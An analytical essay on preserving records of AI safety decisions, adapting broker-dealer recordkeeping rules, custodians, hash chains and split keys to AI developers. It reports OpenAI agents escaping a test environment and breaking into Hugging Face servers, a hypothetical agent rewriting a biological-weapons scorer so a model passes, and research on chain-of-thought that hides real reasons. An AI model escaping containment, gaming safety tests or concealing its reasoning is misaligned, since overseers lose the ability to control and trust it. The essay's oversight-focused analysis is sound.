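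A company that starts preserving records only when it expects a lawsuit also has an incentive not to look for problems. If an engineer writes that a model could hurt someone and the company may be liable, that warning could help show that the company should have expected a claim. A manager who understands this may prefer to hear it aloud. A standing duty to keep records removes this worry because the company must keep the message either way, although the manager may still prefer not to have it in writing.

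### The dismissals at OpenAI

The evidence closest to safety decisions comes from a dispute at OpenAI over communication with outsiders. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate.

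OpenAI says its own investigation found that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), but did not publish the details.

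In their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they did not leak information to the press and do not believe that they exceeded the mandates of their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and say that the policies were still "being developed in real time". Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. He says that senior people at OpenAI knew this and that sensitive details were removed before any material was shared.

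By contrast, OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting, and according to the letter, IT failed to remove the access when Wang asked. Wang then opened a sensitive e-mail by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's complaint concerns how the three handled information. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of using an app that keeps no record, and neither account proves that they used off-channel messaging. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the investigation's findings and the policies in force at the time. Those policies should be easy to establish if OpenAI kept dated versions.

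Forlini reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI said verbally and not in writing that the reason for the dismissal was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI may well have written its reasons down internally, but if it did not, a later inquiry into what it said at that meeting would depend on the participants' memories.

The researchers also wrote that communications about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak" and to work as they had before. This is a serious concern, but the evidence for it is thin. The three had already left, they did not say how many people felt this way, and anyone who had become afraid would be unlikely to say so publicly. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in denying it.

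The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that an internal OpenAI memo agreed with the researchers' recommendations. If the rules were clear and written down, the company could enforce them fairly and cautious employees would not have to treat every conversation with an evaluator as a risk. The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but the November agreements suggest that it did not.

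### Does recording make people less frank?

A company that keeps every message may preserve warnings that managers would later prefer to forget, but it may also discourage employees from writing those warnings down. Google's employees plainly felt freer when their chats disappeared, and the Wall Street messaging cases show that people will move to private apps even when their employer forbids it. Neither example shows whether recording reduces total disagreement or just moves some of it elsewhere.

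The US Federal Reserve provides a better test because researchers could compare what members of its interest rate committee said before and after they knew that the public would eventually read it. The committee had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, but most members did not know until October 1993 that typed transcripts survived. The Federal Reserve then began to publish the transcripts, each about five years after the meeting.

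Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the language of the same meetings and also found more conformity, but saw signs that less experienced members prepared more carefully. On their measure of influence, the benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity.

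People at an AI company might be less cautious than members of this committee, because their records would normally go to an examiner or a court and not to the public. But they might also be more cautious, because an engineer's message could cause the employer to lose a lawsuit and the engineer may fear for their job, while a central banker who says something foolish risks embarrassment. The committee's transcripts also can't show what members started to say in private before the meetings.

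These studies are good evidence that recording has drawbacks. They are a reason to be careful with a rule that covers every casual exchange, but a much weaker reason to let a company delete test results or a formal objection to a release, because people write those knowing that others will read them.

### What an agent's log leaves out

AI agents now do some of the work that employees used to discuss. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and checking the results. Each step passes through software that can record it. As with a trading system, and unlike with a trader, the record doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to use the approved app.

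But a developer still has to capture the steps and keep them. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, kept transcripts of sessions on the user's own computer for 30 days by default. Companies could also export events to their own monitoring systems, but by default the export included only the length of users' instructions, not the text. There are good privacy reasons for this. Users could change both settings, but a company that relied on the defaults could lose the transcripts after a month and be left with a list of actions without the instructions that led to them.

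In another version of the release example, an engineer asks an agent to "fix the scorer" after the model fails its biological weapons test. The log might show this:

| Time | What the log records |
| --- | --- |
| 14:02 | The agent opens the scoring file |
| 14:06 | It changes the rule for partly correct answers |
| 14:09 | It runs the scoring again, and the result falls below the threshold |
| 14:11 | It reports that the scorer is fixed |

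The log is complete, so it would show when the score changed and which instruction led to the change, but not whether the old rule was wrong or the engineer wanted a passing score. If a manager had said in person that the release could not be delayed again, the log would not include that either.

Many agents also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This can be very useful to an investigator, but it may not give the real reason for an action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this at Anthropic by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. Korbak and colleagues say in their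 letter that the monitorability of the most advanced models "is degrading", and that Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra-class models.

An investigator would therefore do better to treat an agent's written reasoning as a witness statement than as a recording of its motives. The logged actions are stronger evidence, and an investigator who also has the model version, the files and the original instruction can rerun the task to see whether the agent makes the same change, which is impossible with a conversation between two engineers. One rerun may differ from the original because models vary between attempts, but twenty would show whether the change was typical.

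## Applying the broker-dealer rules to one AI release decision

Most published proposals for AI safety records concern what developers should log or what auditors may read. They focus less on who could still produce the records if the developer refused or went out of business, the problem that Rule 17a-4's undertakings address.

### What researchers and officials have proposed

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single time-ordered log of technical events, such as tests and deployments, and human decisions, such as approvals and waivers. Each decision entry would name the person responsible and give a reason, which American securities rules seldom require. The paper cites the EU's AI Act and a US risk management framework, but no securities rule. It does not prescribe one way to store the log, so a company might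 use write-once storage, have an outside service timestamp its log, or let a neutral party keep a ledger for several organisations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors have access to incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and be able to interview staff. It draws on securities regulation, modelling the supervision of AI auditors on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies and was created after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes auditors who would see everything they need but work for the developer.

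Other proposals use securities regulation to get information published or models tested. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC specify which AI risks and incidents companies must disclose. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has filed standards with the SEC that would require companies to have their AI risk policies independently examined each year, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

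In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit models to it up to thirty days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a similar body that month. Such a body would have the results of its own tests but might not have the results of the developer's tests.

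### Six records and their triggers

The example of the AI developer that tests its model twice can show what outside custody would add. Suppose a score above 50 on the biological weapons test requires extra safeguards. In March 2026 the model scores 62. An engineer then changes the scoring, the model scores 44 on the second test, and a manager approves the release. The harm occurs in September 2027.

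The list below adapts the broker-dealer rules to this case, and no law or published proposal contains it. The custodian, meaning whoever stores the records, is an outside company here.

| Record | What triggers it | Minimum retention | Holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test plan, with scoring method and threshold | The decision to run a test, before the first run | Ten years after release | Developer and custodian |
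| Raw results | The start of every run, including abandoned ones | Ten years after release | Developer; custodian has an encrypted copy |
| Risk memo | A formal proposal to release the model | Ten years after release | Developer and custodian |
| Dissent | An employee's objection, or the approver's statement that there was none | Ten years after release | Developer and custodian |
| Approval | The decision to release, before the software will publish the model | Ten years after release | Developer and custodian |
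| Incident report | An employee's first suspicion that the model caused serious harm | Five years after any investigation ends | Developer, custodian and the authority |

Under these rules, the engineer would have to file a new version of the test plan and give a reason for the change before rerunning the test. The records would show a score of 62 under the old method and 44 under the new one. An investigator could not tell from the records which method was better, but could rescore the raw answers both ways.

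Software would create the results record when a run starts and number the runs in order, so a file containing run 2 but no run 1 would show a gap. The release software would not publish the model without the approval. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar rule for high-risk uses, requiring approval before any deployment.

Requiring approval only before a public release may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The developer should therefore need the same approval before using a powerful new model widely inside the company.

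Ten years matches the EU's retention period for technical documentation, so developers that sell in Europe would not have to learn a new one. If the developer never releases the model, the period could run from the last test. An incident report should stop the deletion of the other five records. In *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, a single legal hold blocks every deletion in the archive, even a forced one. This keeps more records than necessary, but nobody has to identify each relevant file before its lock expires.

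The list leaves out ordinary chat because recording it may make people less frank. The developer could keep chat for three years on its own systems, as broker-dealers do, without sending it to an outsider.

### Four ways to hold the records

The table compares four designs, each used alone. In the two designs with an outsider, the developer keeps its own files in ordinary editable storage, and the outsider has promised to produce records for an authority. The outcomes are inferences from how the designs work and from the broker-dealer cases, since nobody appears to have tested the four side by side.

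| Event | Internal write-once storage | Internal audit trail | Outsider with access only | Outsider with its own copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits a result after the incident | The lock blocks the edit | The log shows it, unless an administrator alters the log | The outsider may see only the edited result | The two copies differ |
| The developer refuses a request | The authority must use its legal powers | The authority must use its legal powers | The outsider can help until it loses its login | The outsider can produce the record if it can read it |
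| The developer collapses or is sold | Records may survive but be hard to reach | The same, and harder to rebuild | Access probably ends | The copy survives if somebody pays for it |
| The custodian makes an error | A wrong setting can lose records | Unlogged changes are unrecoverable | The outsider may leak or misreport, but should not destroy anything | The developer's file survives a deletion; a leak could be serious |
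| A manager decides by telephone | No record of the call | No record of the call | No record, but interviews may help | No record of the call |

### An edited result

In October 2027 an employee tries to change the first score from 62 to 44. Write-once storage blocks the change. An audit-trail system allows it but keeps the old score and records the employee's identity, so an examiner can recover the 62.

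An administrator may be able to alter the log too. Many designs try to expose this with a hash chain. Each record gets a short code, or hash, that also depends on the code before it. If the first three records are r₁, r₂ and r₃, and H is the function that computes the code, then:

h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(r₂, h₁), h₃ = H(r₃, h₂)

If the employee changes only r₁, h₁ no longer matches and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. But someone who controls the storage can recompute all three codes, and the altered chain will then pass the check. *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its design and recommends regularly sending the latest code to an independent timestamping service. The original h₃ would then be held outside the company, and the recomputed h₃ would not match it.

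An outsider who holds the latest code can also detect whether anyone has cut the chain short. Replaying the chain can't show this, because if someone deletes the last ten entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues seem to overlook this problem, since they write that replaying a chain does show whether it has been cut short.

This is an easy improvement to either internal design, because the code that Ojewale and colleagues use is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the test. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) applies the same idea to a wealth-management firm whose adviser has left, so that a regulator can check the firm's records of AI-assisted advice without trusting the firm's systems. But a code can't restore the 62, and the SEC objected to such codes in 2003 for the same reason.

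An outsider with access but not custody who logs in after the edit sees 44 and has little reason to doubt it. One who read the result in March 2026 might remember it or have notes. Evaluators can see a great deal through access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But no evaluator reads every log, and notes are weaker evidence than the file.

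An outsider with its own copy can produce the original score, but only if the developer's system sends that copy automatically at the end of each run. If the developer sends its files once a quarter, staff have up to three months to edit them first.

### A refusal, a collapse and a mistake

If the developer refuses to hand over the first run, the authority's only options under both internal designs are subpoenas, fines and lawsuits. An outsider with access can fetch the file until the developer cancels the outsider's login, and a developer that plans to refuse has good reason to cancel it first. The outsider should therefore have to report a lost login within a day, a duty that Rule 17a-4 doesn't impose on designated third parties.

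An outsider with its own readable copy can hand over the file without the developer's help. Its contract must allow this, because a confidentiality agreement with no exception for authorities could block production just as a lost password could. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason. This is a useful sanction because refusing would count against the developer even if the auditor never saw the file.

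If the developer goes bankrupt in 2027, its write-once files may be intact on a cloud provider's servers, but the bill will be unpaid and the people who understood the files will have left. An audit trail would be harder to preserve, because somebody has to keep the software running to rebuild earlier versions. An outsider's login would probably stop working when the systems shut down. A buyer might keep everything running, but it might also prefer not to find evidence of a liability it has just bought.

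*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that when the AI company Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, its customers had to move to other systems at their own expense. The paper proposes keeping an AI agent's governance record separate from the model the agent runs on. Builder.ai's customers were trying to maintain a service rather than preserve safety evidence, but their case shows how little time a collapse may leave for rescuing data. A custodian's own copy would survive, as long as the developer had paid for all ten years in advance or an industry fund took over the bill.

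Custodians also make mistakes. With write-once storage, an administrator may set the wrong retention period, and the error can go unnoticed for a long time, as happened with the vendor that failed to protect J.P. Morgan's e-mails. In an audit-trail system, the log itself may be incomplete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when two programs wrote to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. A better-built log should lose far fewer, but AI developers run many tests in parallel, so they should check for this fault.

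An outsider with read-only access can't accidentally delete the developer's files, though it can leak or misreport what it saw. An outsider with a copy can lose it, but the developer still has the original. If the original and the copy each have a 1% chance of loss over ten years and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. The losses are independent only if deleting the developer's file doesn't also delete the custodian's copy, so the custodian should accept new files from the developer but never instructions to delete old ones.

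### A decision made by telephone

The manager calls the head of testing and says that the release cannot slip again and the scoring needs another look. No storage design captures the call. An outsider working in the building has a small advantage because they can interview the people involved, if those people are willing to talk.

The approval record would partly fill the gap. The manager could still pressure colleagues by telephone, but could not release the model without signing a statement of who decided, why, and whether anyone had objected. If the manager lied in that statement, an authority could punish the lie.

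### Encrypted copies and the key

The custodian does not need to be able to read the files it stores, so the developer can encrypt each one before sending it. Encryption protects trade secrets and dangerous biological details from the custodian's staff and from anyone who breaks into its systems.

If only the developer has the key, however, the copy helps much less. It would still reveal an edited result if a court forced the developer to decrypt it. But a developer that refuses a request can also refuse to supply the key, and one that collapses may lose it. The custodian would then hold files that it could not produce in readable form, much like some cloud providers that store broker-dealers' records.

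Giving the custodian a full key solves this but brings back the risk of theft. A better arrangement is to split the key among the developer, the custodian and a court or regulator, so that any two of them can open a file but none can do so alone. Cryptographers call this secret sharing. If the key is 7, for example, each party could receive one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on the line y = 7 + 3x. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A party with only one point cannot rule out any key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any value. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around.

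With a split key, the custodian and the court can open the file even if the developer refuses or no longer exists. Someone who steals the custodian's files and its share of the key still can't read the files. The developer would need protection from the custodian and the court, such as immediate notice whenever they open the file and a record of who requested it.

The developer might also upload meaningless data, deliberately or by mistake, so two of the parties should decrypt a random sample of the files at a secure site and check it. If 5% of the files were bad, a sample of 60 would include at least one bad file about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

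### Objections to an outside copy

Developers worry most openly about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators inside their offices might take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators, wants the same access as a company's internal assessors and the freedom to publish. One of Reuters' sources said that valuable secrets and evidence of risk are often the same information, which makes these positions hard to reconcile.

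Storage avoids much of this conflict because a custodian of encrypted files doesn't read them until a dispute arises. When someone has to read them, the developer and the authority can use an arrangement from company mergers that Brundage and colleagues describe. A small "clean team" sees the confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

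Hazardous detail is harder to handle, because the raw answers from a biological weapons test might help someone build a weapon. The custodian could receive the date, model version, scoring method and score in readable form, and the questions and answers only in encrypted form or as a hash. This protects the public but weakens the outside record, because an investigator can't rescore the answers from a hash. For the most dangerous tests, a government laboratory may be a better custodian than a private company.

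A second store of records also gives thieves a second target. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. A custodian of test records would be less attractive because it would not need the models themselves, and using a separate custodian for each developer would limit the damage from one break-in. Insiders could also misuse the records. PLANSPONSOR quotes SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce's warning that an ill-intentioned regulator might use the Consolidated Audit Trail, the central database of share and option orders, to stalk "personal or political enemies". These risks are a good argument against keeping readable copies of everything, but a much weaker one against keeping encrypted copies with a split key.

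The cost of storage is probably manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of an AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous access several million dollars a year. Most of that presumably pays for experts' time, so keeping six kinds of record should cost much less, although a very secure site would raise the cost. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as the state AI laws already do for most of their duties.

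Developers may also fear that the records will help people sue them. A court can already order a developer to produce relevant records that it still has, so an outside copy mainly makes the records harder to lose. But the six duties would create new evidence, some of which would embarrass developers that did nothing wrong. A law could let the custodian produce records only to named authorities and leave private plaintiffs to ask the developer. The records could also help the developer in court. If the engineer had a good reason to change the scoring, an explanation dated March 2026 would be more convincing than the engineer's memory years later.

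Finally, a custodian may be reluctant to report a developer whose fees it depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded AI evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the issuers they rated. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A custodian would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers. Custodians that also store records for banks or hospitals could meet the limit more easily.

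The conflict of interest is smaller for a custodian than for an evaluator, because checking whether a file exists takes less judgement than deciding whether a model is safe. But a custodian can still delay, or fail to mention that the files have stopped arriving. An authority could reduce this pressure by assigning custodians and paying them from a levy on all developers.

### What AI developers lack

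A broker-dealer needs registration to operate and can lose it, so a serious recordkeeping failure threatens the whole business. AI developers need no comparable licence. Hassabis's proposal would eventually create something close to one, because testing would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

Broker-dealers also expect examiners to visit, whereas AI developers still mostly choose their own examiners. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. This resembled an industry examination, but METR could not compel any company to take part. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a step towards routine examination. Without regular checks, an outside archive could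 stay half empty for years before anyone noticed. Even with examiners, twelve broker-dealers broke the write-once rule on a large scale until 2016.

The lack of standard records is partly a scientific problem. Broker-dealers know what an order memorandum must contain, and an examiner can compare one firm's with another's, but AI developers use different tests and change them often. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests is safe or has learned in training to game them. A custodian can therefore preserve a test result intact even if no one knows how to interpret it.

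A regulator could create some of these conditions, but the form it should take is disputed. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, has examined whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

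The harms also differ. When a broker-dealer cheats its customers, good records help investigators work out who lost what, and a court can often order repayment. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the records can't undo the damage, but they can help authorities decide what to do about the developer's next model. A manager who knows that the first score is already held outside the company may also think harder before approving the release.
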